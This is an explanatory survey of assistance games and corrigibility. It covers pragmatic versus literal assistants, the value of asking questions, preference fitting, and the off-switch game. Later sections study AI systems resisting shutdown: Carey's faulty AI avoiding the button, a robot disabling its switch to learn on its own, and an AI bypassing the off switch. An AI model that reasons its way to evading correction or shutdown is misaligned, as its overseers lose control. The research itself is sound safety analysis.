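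With 20 states of the repository and 8 possible date formats, the POMDP has 160 hidden states. In a general cooperative game where each player makes private observations, the hidden state must also include each player's whole history. With ten possible observations per step, each player has 100,000 possible histories after five steps. However, the reduction requires the coordinator to choose among $|A^A|\cdot|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ instructions, which is 262,144 with four actions per player and 8 formats. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how to avoid searching most of them, since the human knows everything and their best action can be computed directly.

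Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends on the past only through the current state and the assistant's belief. Suppose two conversations lead to the same repository and the same 73% belief that a test is outdated, one through a single telling remark and the other through three vague ones. Later rewards depend on the state, $\theta$ and what the players do next. The belief captures everything each conversation revealed about $\theta$, so both conversations leave the players with the same problem. The human's policy can depend on the assistant's belief because the human has seen everything the assistant has seen and can work out that belief.

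The theorem requires $\theta$ to be the only information that one side has and the other lacks. In a real project, the agent may have read a log that the developer has forgotten, and the developer may remember a meeting that the repository doesn't record. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies games where each side can have its own observations. In such games, a belief about $\theta$ is no longer guaranteed to be enough.

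### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with a human and a robot who make office supplies. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The human knows $\theta$, but the robot knows only that it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

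A human who acts as if alone makes two staples when $\theta<\tfrac12$ and two paperclips when $\theta>\tfrac12$. After seeing two staples, the robot believes that $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and ½, with a mean of ¼. The reward is linear in $\theta$, so the expected reward depends only on this mean. Ninety staples are worth $90\times 0.75=67.5$ in expectation, against 50 for the even mix and 22.5 for ninety paperclips. The robot therefore makes staples, bringing the total to 92, worth $92(1-\theta)$. This averages $92\times 0.75=69$ over $\theta<\tfrac12$, and by symmetry the average is the same when $\theta>\tfrac12$ and both make paperclips.

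When $\theta=0.49$, making two staples earns the human 1.02. The robot then makes 90 more staples, bringing the total to 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each item, they earn only 1, but the robot infers that they hardly care which item they get and makes 50 of each. This brings the total to 51, so giving up 0.02 at first gains the human about 4 overall.

One of each always leads to 51 items of each kind, worth exactly 51. That beats the staples when $92(1-\theta)<51$, which means $\theta>41/92\approx 0.446$. By symmetry it beats the paperclips when $\theta<51/92\approx 0.554$. A human who makes one of each between these cut-offs can expect

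$$2\int_0^{41/92}92(1-\theta)\,d\theta+51\times\frac{10}{92}\approx 63.73+5.54=69.27.$$

The robot's replies are still its best responses to this new human. For example, if the human makes one of each, the robot's mean for $\theta$ is ½, so 50 of each is worth 50, while 90 of either has an expected worth of 45.

This proves that the best way to act alone need not be the best way to teach, as the earlier coffee example suggested. The gain is small, though, at 0.27 or about 0.4%, and comparing some other cases shows why.

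| What the robot has to go on | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it ignores the human's items) | 51.50 |
| The choice of a human who acts as if alone | 69.00 |
| The choice of a human who teaches | 69.27 |
| The true value of $\theta$ | 69.28 |

Ordinary behaviour already reveals nearly everything the robot can use. Teaching recovers almost all of what remains, but very little remains.

Teaching helps more when efficient behaviour reveals less about the reward function. In another test, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a simulated human steer a robot around a grid, then the robot acted alone from a random position. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A teaching demonstrator also visited other rewarding places. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knows the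 true reward function. Over 500 random reward functions, teaching cut regret from 11.3 to 0.2 when the reward had three features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 when it had ten. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a slightly noisy human. If it expected perfect behaviour, many reward functions were consistent with the same path, and no demonstration could distinguish them.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* describes a more extreme case, in which the human is still learning what they like. The human repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure. Without help, this person never stops returning to poor options. But each choice reveals whether the last option succeeded, so a robot that makes the final selection can do as well as the best possible learner who sees the rewards directly.

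### Pedagogic humans and pragmatic assistants

A pedagogic human chooses actions partly for what the assistant will infer from them. A pragmatic assistant assumes the human does this and interprets the actions accordingly, while a literal assistant assumes the human acts as if alone. People often interpret each other pragmatically. If a colleague says "some of the tests pass", we conclude that some fail, because otherwise the colleague would have said "all".

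Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, build this into the noisily rational human by letting the action value depend on the assistant's belief:

$$\pi^H(a^H\mid s,b,a^A;\theta)\propto e^{\beta Q(s,b,a^H,a^A;\theta)}.$$

The definition is circular because the value of an action depends on what the assistant will infer from it, and that inference depends on how likely each kind of human is to take the action. The solution is a fixed point, where the human's choices and the assistant's interpretation are consistent with each other.

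In one example, a human in a kitchen wants soup, but the robot thinks they want salad. Only the salad contains spinach. The human has a chance to add spinach but waits. A literal robot fails to work out the right recipe, while a pragmatic one infers that the human wants soup, because a person who wanted salad would have added the spinach. With four possible recipes and $\beta=5$, the pragmatic pair cook the right meal 97% of the time and the literal pair 46%. With a very noisy human ($\beta=1$), the figures are 29% and 24%. These results were calculated using a model in place of a real human, so they show what the reasoning can achieve when the robot's assumption about the human is correct.

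A literal assistant can also be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a human and a robot building one of two four-block shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and then the robot will each add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1.

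Suppose the human wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it only 20% probability. The human places a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this, and that someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. Its belief in the wide shape rises to

$$\frac{0.2\times 1}{0.2\times 1+0.8\times 0.5}=\frac13,$$

so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human starts on top instead, the robot is certain that they want the tall shape and adds a block at the side. Either way it builds the wrong thing. The same happens whenever the robot starts below one third, however rational it takes the human to be.

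A pragmatic robot gets this right. A human who wants the tall shape has a reason to start on top, because that leaves a literal robot in no doubt, whereas a side block might mislead it. The pragmatic robot therefore concludes that a side block means the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning solves the whole game when every goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by giving it. The blocks meet both conditions, since a human who wants the tall shape loses nothing by starting on top. The office supplies don't, because at $\theta=0.49$ the human loses 0.02 by signaling. The robot's certainty also depends on the human being perfectly rational, and noise in the human's choices leaves some doubt.

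### Part of the environment or a player?

If we fix the human's policy in an assistance game, the assistant faces a single-agent POMDP, which Laidlaw and colleagues call an assistance POMDP. Its solution is the assistant's best response to that human. The hidden-goal MDP is an early version of this model. In the office-supplies game, fixing a human who acts as if alone limits the pair to 69. They can gain the last 0.27 only if the human's policy changes too.

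A simulated human with a fixed policy can still teach the assistant, as when a modeller writes the cut-offs 41/92 and 51/92 into the policy, but won't adapt when the assistant changes. Real users do adapt, and designers can't program them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their optimal pair of policies assumes perfect coordination before play begins, which is not feasible with real people.

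Without that coordination, the two sides may settle on different conventions. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human who presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing red to ask for red is more natural, but pressing red to ask for blue works equally well if both sides expect it. Some conventions are worse than others. Hadfield-Menell constructs a game in which a human picks at random between two equally good demonstrations and the robot ignores which one they chose. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, but both would do better if the human used the choice to signal information and the robot acted on it. Pairs who work together repeatedly have more chance to find a good convention, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies learning over repeated interactions of this kind.

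A designer who doesn't know whether users will teach has to decide how the assistant should interpret them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that one mistake is never better than the other. Write $U_{TP}$ for the shared payoff when the human teaches (T) and the robot is pragmatic (P), and use A for a human who acts as if alone and L for a literal robot. Then

$$U_{TP}\ge U_{TL}\ge U_{AL}\ge U_{AP}.$$

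The first step holds because the pragmatic robot is the best response to a human who teaches. The second holds because teaching is at least as good as acting alone when the robot is literal. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. A robot that wrongly assumes the human is teaching therefore does at least as badly as one that wrongly assumes the human is not.

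The block game shows what is at stake. With the wide shape at 20%, the expected rewards are as follows.

| | Human acts as if alone | Human teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot is always right when people are teaching it. When they aren't teaching, it misreads half of those who want the tall shape, because they happened to start at the side. In this example, the pragmatic robot is right more often than the literal one only if more than half of users teach.

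Milli and Dragan tested robots on demonstrations from 60 online participants, who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. The robot had to infer which colours were safe. In half the conditions, people scored points only for themselves. In the other half, they knew that a learner would see their demonstration and that they would share in the learner's score. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot, which assumes they are not, did slightly better than the pragmatic robot, which assumes they are, but the difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, and that this hurts a pragmatic robot more. Letting the robot estimate how pedagogic each person was did not help.

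Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even when its model of them is wrong. This is true in the block game, where a human who learns the convention can get either shape from the pragmatic robot, but no one who wants the wide shape ever gets it from the literal robot. The average score hides this difference because the literal robot's 1.6 looks like a good result even though the same fifth of users fail every time.

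## What does an agent do differently when it plans ahead?

An agent that plans ahead will sometimes ask a question, or let someone stop it, where a myopic agent would act. In the failing export test, for example, the agent could repair the function, which the developer wants with probability 0.6, or update the test. With the same rewards as before (1 for the right edit, 0 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for asking) but no discounting, asking first has an expected reward of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for repairing the function immediately.

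The gain from asking, before subtracting the cost, is the value of information. If $g$ is what the user wants and $U(a,g)$ is the worth of action $a$ to someone who wants $g$, this is

$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[\max_a U(a,g)\big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}_g\big[U(a,g)\big].$$

The first term is the agent's expected reward if it learns $g$ before choosing, and the second is its expected reward if it has to choose now. The difference here is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With rewards of 1 and 0, the agent should ask whenever $1-\max p$ exceeds the penalty for asking, where $\max p$ is the probability of the most likely goal. If the penalty is 0.1, the agent should stop asking once it is 90% sure of the goal.

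Information is useful only if it can change what the agent does. Suppose the developer answers carelessly and names the right edit a fraction $q$ of the time. If $q$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent should do A whatever the answer is, so asking doesn't help. If $q$ is above 0.6, the agent should follow the answer, and it succeeds with probability $q$. Asking reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so it is worthwhile only when $q$ is above 0.7.

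### The same case under preference fitting

Suppose a company trains its agent on comparisons of single replies. Each rater has a request like this one in mind and knows what they meant by it. The 60% who wanted A prefer A to the question, because the question only delays them, while those who wanted B prefer the question, because A is wrong. So A beats the question 60% of the time. By the same reasoning, A and the question each beat B 60% of the time.

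Set the question's reward to 0. By symmetry, A has some reward $r$ and B has $-r$. With equal numbers of all three pairs, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A the same total share of wins that the raters gave it:

$$\sigma(r)+\sigma(2r)=0.6+0.6,$$

which gives $r\approx 0.27$. The fit is a compromise, since it predicts that A beats the question 57% of the time and B 63% of the time. But it puts A first, and an agent trained to maximise this reward does A without asking.

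The raters themselves would have been better off with an agent that asks, at 0.9 against 0.6 on average. None of them misreported anything. They judged the replies knowing what they wanted, and the agent has to choose without knowing it. (Raters who foresee the later turns may vote differently.)

The problem gets worse when mistakes do more harm. Suppose the wrong edit corrupts a customer's records and is worth −10. The expected value of doing A is then 0.6 − 4 = −3.4, and the agent should ask unless it is more than 99% sure. But the raters' votes stay the same, because those who wanted A still prefer A and those who wanted B already preferred the question.

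| Worth of a wrong edit | Value of doing A | Value of asking | Raters who prefer A to the question | Fitted reward of A (question = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 60% | 0.27 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 60% | 0.27 |
| −10 | −3.4 | 0.9 | 60% | 0.27 |

Less decisive raters would provide more useful data. Suppose each rater chooses with the logistic probability that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and values the question at 0.9 because the right edit follows it. Then 43% prefer A to the question when a wrong edit is worth 0, and 31% do when it is worth −10. These raters make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so how often they make mistakes is evidence about the stakes, which raters who never make mistakes can't provide.

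### Learning the reward first and acting later

Better raters alone would not fix this. Suppose the reward model captured the exact odds, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) restates a standard result about Markov decision processes, that an agent unsure of its reward function behaves as if the average of the possible reward functions were the true one. On average, A is worth 0.6, B 0.4 and asking the question −0.1, so the agent does A. The result holds only if the agent cannot learn more about the reward, because the average leaves out the value of what the agent could learn by asking.

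*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Shah, Freire and colleagues, turns this point into a general comparison, which Rohin Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL. It describes a reward learner as having two separate modules. One interacts with the human and estimates the reward, possibly as a probability distribution. The other uses that estimate to maximise expected reward. An assistant does both jobs in one module, so its plans can include learning more about the reward later.

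Shah and colleagues show that reward learning is equivalent to assistance restricted to two phases. The human and the agent communicate only in the first phase, and the agent acts in the second. An unrestricted assistant could also follow a two-phase plan, so the best assistant can never do worse than the best reward learner. It does better whenever the best plan mixes acting and learning.

Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistant makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks her which she wants, and adds the filling. A reward learner can't form this plan, because it has to finish asking questions before it starts work. It has to either guess the filling, which succeeds a third of the time if all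 three are equally likely, or wait until Alice is back to make the crust.

The restriction also affects which questions an agent asks. A household robot trying to learn Alice's whole reward function might ask when she likes to eat, what colour she would paint the house, and where she would hide if Martians landed, since each answer would tell it something about her preferences. An assistant asks only questions whose answers could affect its likely plans, so it wouldn't ask about Martians unless a landing seemed likely. This again follows from the value of information, since an answer that won't change any action doesn't justify interrupting her.

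An assistant can also learn by watching while it helps. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the assistant can fetch the mixing bowl at once. The reward learner would have to watch her bake the whole pie before it could help with the next one.

These comparisons concern ideal agents. Shah says the paper is about whether the optimal behaviour is what we want, not how to produce it. He also distinguishes what a system does from how developers train it, and thinks human feedback could train a system that behaves as an assistant. A language model is less restricted than the robot in these examples because it can infer a user's intent during the conversation. The argument therefore counts against agents that treat preference learning as finished, not against using preference comparisons as data.

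### Irreversible actions

An agent that plans ahead will sometimes act without asking because it can fix a mistake later. Suppose the developer will notice a wrong edit, and the agent can then undo it and make the right one, which reduces the payoff by $d$. Doing A first is worth $0.6+0.4(1-d)=1-0.4d$. Asking is worth 0.9, so doing A first is better whenever $d$ is below 0.25. An agent working on a separate copy of the code can often try something without asking, while an agent about to delete a database should ask, even if the developer's request is equally ambiguous in both cases.

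Irreversible actions are a problem for learning theory as well. Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees in effect try every possible behaviour, which doesn't work if one of them does permanent damage. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) instead let the agent ask a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. They prove that both its regret and its number of questions can grow more slowly than the number of steps, even with infinitely many states and no resets. For instance, if the number of questions equalled the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million, so the share of steps on which it needs help would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

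An agent can lower its average risk per step and still expect more catastrophes over a longer run. A 1% chance of catastrophe at each of 10,000 steps gives an expected 100 catastrophes, while a 0.1% chance at each of a million steps gives 1,000. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) therefore aims for a stronger guarantee, that the total chance of catastrophe goes to zero as the run gets longer. Earlier methods that didn't use outside help had to assume that the agent already knew a safe policy, returned periodically to a safe starting point, and could observe how dangerous its actions were. An agent deployed in a company's live systems may meet none of these conditions, but it can usually ask someone for help.

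These theorems assume the agent has a mentor who can help. They show that an agent can become self-sufficient without learning from disasters, but not that any current training method produces such an agent.

### The off-switch game

An agent can also get information by letting a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* studies a robot considering an action worth $U$ to a human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

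Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to $U$ = +10 and 0.4 to $U$ = −20. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 8 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, a rational human allows the action only when $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore prefers to leave the decision to the human, even though its only objective is to maximize $U$ and it was given no rule about off switches.

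Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. They compare this with the theorem that free information never has negative value. The robot learns from the human's decision whether $U$ is above or below zero, just as the coding agent learned from the developer's answer which edit to make.

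Waiting can be better for the robot than acting or switching itself off because the human's choice depends on $U$. If a random event, such as a lightning strike, decided whether the robot went ahead, waiting would be worth only a fraction of the action's expected value, and at least one of the other two options would be as good or better. A robot that treats the off switch as a random hazard therefore has reason to avoid it.

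Human error has a similar effect. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. If the action has a 0.9 probability of being good and a 0.1 probability of being bad, acting immediately is worth 9 − 2 = 7. Waiting is worth $9(1-e)-2e=9-11e$, so waiting is better only if $e$ is below 2/11, or about 18%.

| Chance that the action is good | Act immediately | Switch off | Wait for a human who never errs | Waiting is best if the human errs less than |
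|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 2% |

The more confident the robot is, the better the human's judgment has to be for the robot to defer. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is confident and mistaken uses the same reasoning, so it can fail to defer when it should.

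If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its incentive to wait has a simple form:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\Big]-|\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here $\pi^H$ is the probability that the human allows the action, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The first term offsets this loss when the robot is uncertain and the human is more likely to allow better actions. Real people's errors may not follow a simple formula, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice then depends on only five statistics.

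Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how uncertain a robot should be in a version of the game where it first receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty. Making it more uncertain than the evidence justified gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

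### What if the robot's model is wrong?

The theorem assumes that the robot's belief about $U$ is reasonable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops this assumption. (An AI is "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down.) In the paper's example, an unknown parameter $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth $2-52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if it is 1, while a safe action is worth 1. One time in ten, a programming error flips the sign of the $\theta$ term, and the AI believes the risky action is worth $2+52\theta$.

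The faulty AI expects a payoff of either 2 or 54 from the risky action. Both are more than 1, so it takes that action whatever it believes about $\theta$. If the human can order a shutdown before the payoff arrives, the order is still evidence about $\theta$, but no value of $\theta$ would make the AI stop. The order therefore has no value of information, and the AI carries on. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and $\theta=1$, the human loses 50, which lowers the expected total by 2.5. Since the other cases yield at most 2, no human strategy can bring the expected total above zero.

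Hard-coding the AI to obey a shutdown order helps. The human recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the AI does anything else. This yields 1 when the AI works properly and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty AI can take a route on which the button doesn't work, it will. Carey tried rewarding the AI for shutting down. With a large reward, a working AI shuts down too and achieves nothing. With a reward equal to what the AI would otherwise expect to get, it leaves the button alone if avoiding it brings a small loss, and avoids it if there is a small gain, for example because it can reuse the button's hardware.

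Carey chose these numbers to make the point, and they don't show how common such errors would be. But a shutdown button is meant for cases where something else has already gone wrong, so a button that works only when the reward function and the prior are right has a serious weakness. Carey prefers a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, inside a system that has no incentive to remove it.

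Hadfield-Menell reached a related result in his later thesis. A robot whose model of preferences leaves out something the person cares about keeps making mistakes with positive probability, no matter how many orders it observes.

### Fully updated deference

*Problem of fully updated deference* objects that a robot deferring to a human because the human knows more could instead avoid shutdown, study the human until it has learned all it can, and then act on what it has learned. At that point it has no more reason to defer. If the robot can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now, even before anything has gone wrong.

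The off-switch game shows when this option is attractive. Take the first robot, with odds of 0.6 and 0.4, and suppose the human errs 10% of the time. Waiting for the human is worth 6 − 1.4 = 4.6. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch, give up 0.5 to find out $U$ for itself, and then act only if the action is good. That is worth 5.5. If the human never errs, waiting is worth 6 and the robot can't do better by disabling the switch. So the robot needs another source of information, and it must expect to use it better than the human would. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges the lack of another source as a limitation of its model, where the human's decision is the only evidence available.

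Making the robot believe that it can't learn much by watching people wouldn't fix this, because it would also remove the robot's reason to defer to them. The robot defers only because it thinks people's actions track the true objective, and if they do, it can learn from them.

In the example, however, the detour also benefits the human, who gets 5.5 instead of 4.6. The detour does harm only if the robot's investigation leads it to the wrong $U$. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. It asks people for their favourite colour, and once they answer "red", it no longer needs them.

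The same article prints an exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who makes this argument, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*. Russell replies that an AI could be certain of something so bad only if its designers gave the truth a prior probability of zero. He adds that "keep observing" is itself an action, so unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, people might object to it, and the AI has the usual reason to let them. He also argues that if the AI ends up with an objective only 0.1% away from the right one, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve alone.

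Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering it, which can happen long before the AI is certain. He expects any learning rule people now know how to write down to settle on an average far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needs to switch off, but the AI still wouldn't let people do so.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two sides disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence can correct. Carey's sign error is a small example of an AI ending up with such a model. Russell's 0.1% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an objective can match human preferences nearly everywhere and still leave something out. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives general conditions under which optimising a fixed, incomplete version of someone's preferences leads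 to unlimited losses. Russell is right that a broad enough prior avoids this, but neither side has a way to check whether a prior is broad enough.

### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

Even a robot with the right model may have a reason not to wait. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side have information that the other lacks. In one example, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The AI has some code for the job and knows whether it was written for 1.0 (legacy code) or 2.0 (modern code). All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

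| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the human can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. The human therefore refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agrees on 2.0, where it is +2. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, it gains the 3 points for legacy code on version 1.0 and changes nothing on 2.0, where the human would have agreed anyway. This raises the expected payoff to 7/4, the best possible without communication. The best AI therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though both sides want the same thing and the human is perfectly rational.

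Giving the human more information can make the best AI wait for the human less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best AI always waits when the human sees only the first digit. When the human sees the full version number, the best AI waits if it has one kind of code but runs the other kind without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. When the AI waits, the human can therefore infer which kind of code it has, and combine that with the full version number to avoid the one disastrous combination.

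It would be simpler for the AI to tell the human which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always defers. In the first example, one word ("legacy" or "modern") is enough. The human then approves only the two good combinations, and the payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2. A coding agent that writes "this will also delete last week's backups, go ahead?" is doing the same. But the result requires the AI to communicate its whole observation, and an agent that has read 50,000 lines of code can't do that if the developer will read only three sentences. When the number of possible messages was limited, Garber and colleagues found cases where allowing one more message made the AI defer less.

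Garber and colleagues argue that designers may want an AI to keep deferring to the human even when bypassing the human gives both a higher payoff, because the payoff in a model may not include everything the person cares about. In the first example, an AI that can't communicate and always waits gives up 0.75 in payoff.

### Deference as a separate rule

Some researchers therefore no longer expect deference to follow from uncertainty alone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but attaches a separate shutdown instruction to every act, like an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi ranks the agent's objectives in strict order, with deference and keeping the off switch available above task reward, so that no amount of task reward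 can outweigh them. Nayebi proves that such an agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game, where an agent that only maximises the shared payoff may not be.

This protects deference from a mistaken task reward, which was Carey's main worry. It also gives up the most attractive feature of the original game, in which a robot would let people stop it simply because it wanted to help. Designers now have to specify deference correctly themselves.

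One-shot preference fitting can produce a similar result. If raters consistently prefer replies that stop when the user says stop, stopping scores highest, however sure the agent is that its plan is good. In this respect, an agent trained on single replies may be easier to interrupt than one that considers whether the user is mistaken. But the raters only see what the agent does after it is told to stop. Carey's faulty AI avoided the button before anyone had pressed it, and a rater comparing single replies may see nothing wrong with the step that allowed this.

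## When do the two framings agree?

The simplest case of agreement is a horizon of one step. If the interaction ends with the agent's reply, the action value of that reply equals its immediate reward, so planning further ahead can't improve the choice. Someone who asks for a one-line translation and then leaves is close to this case.

The framings also agree over many exchanges if no reply affects what comes later. The action value of a reply is then its reward plus the expected value of the later exchanges. That expected value is the same for every reply, so the reply with the highest reward also has the highest action value.

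The two framings fully agree only when a reply changes neither the later state of the world nor the agent's later beliefs. An agent with nothing left to learn about the user has no reason to ask questions, but it may still have a reason to plan. The coding agent that already knew the developer wanted the function repaired did better with the slower, cleaner repair, because a quick patch made the next request harder to fulfil.

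### The exact condition

The framings can agree even when replies do have later effects, as long as the fitted reward already includes them. One-shot training produces a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, as shown earlier. For the sequential problem, suppose the same KL penalty applies at every turn and there is no discounting. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, give the standard solution:

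$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big],\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta},$$

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected total reward, minus KL penalties, from state $s$ onwards. It is zero once the interaction has ended. If the user's goal is hidden, $s$ is the whole history and $R$ is an average over the agent's belief about that goal.

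The two policies have the same form, with $r$ in one and $Q^*$ in the other. They are identical exactly when

$$r(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)+c(s)$$

for every reply that the reference policy might give. The term $c(s)$ can be anything that depends only on the state. As in the derivation of DPO, such a term affects neither the comparisons nor the best policy.

Suppose that in the 0.6/0.4 example from the previous section, $\beta=0.5$ and the reference model does A 60% of the time, does B 20% and asks 20%. After the developer answers, it makes the edit they named 90% of the time. If the fitted reward for asking is only its immediate reward of −0.1, the trained policy asks 6% of the time. The turn after the question has a value of $0.5\log(0.9e^{2}+0.1)\approx 0.95$, so $Q^*$ for asking is about 0.85, and the sequential optimum asks 31% of the time. One-shot training would produce the same policy if it gave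 the question a score of 0.85, even though each training example contained only one reply.

### Can raters supply the action value?

Some evidence suggests that people already judge behaviour by what it leads to. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two models of how people compare short stretches of behaviour. The usual model assumes that people prefer whichever stretch earned more reward. The alternative assumes that they prefer the one with less regret, which is the one that departs less from the best possible behaviour. In one example, two walkers each take two steps and lose a point per step. Their rewards are equal, but one has taken the best route towards the goal and the other has ended up four points worse off than necessary. Most people would prefer the first walker's route. Earlier work by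 several of the same researchers found that the regret model fits real people's preferences better.

If people do judge by regret, developers are fitting the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, rather than a reward. This nearly satisfies the condition above, because $V^*(s)$ depends only on the state. It falls short only because Knox and colleagues define $Q^*$ without KL penalties. In the example, leaving them out raises the score for asking from 0.85 to 0.9, and the trained policy asks 33% of the time instead of 31%.

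Judging by consequences is not enough, however, if raters know things that the agent doesn't. The raters in the previous section who wanted A would still prefer it after allowing for the edit that follows a question, because to them A is worth 1 and the question 0.9. The action value has to be calculated from the agent's information. Averaging numerical scores from the same people would solve this problem, since A would get 0.6 and the question 0.9. Comparisons don't solve it, because they record that 60% preferred A but omit the margins, which were 0.1 for that 60% and 0.9 for the 40% who preferred the question.

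Raters also need some idea of how the agent will behave afterwards. *Q\** assumes the best possible continuation, but people may judge a learner against its present behaviour. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) models feedback as the advantage of the learner's current policy $\pi$, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q_\pi(s,a)-V_\pi(s)$, where $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward of following $\pi$ from $s$. Under this model, a trainer praises a mediocre action when it improves on what the learner usually does, and criticises the same action once the learner has become better. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a learner trained on such feedback converges, although a learner can converge without finding the best policy.

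### A question that nobody uses

Suppose the current model does A regardless of the developer's answer. Asking is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 from doing A at once. A far-sighted rater who knows the model well will correctly rate asking below doing A at once.

| What the rater's score measures | Doing A | Asking, if the model ignores answers | Asking, if the model uses answers |
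|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| What the present model will achieve | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
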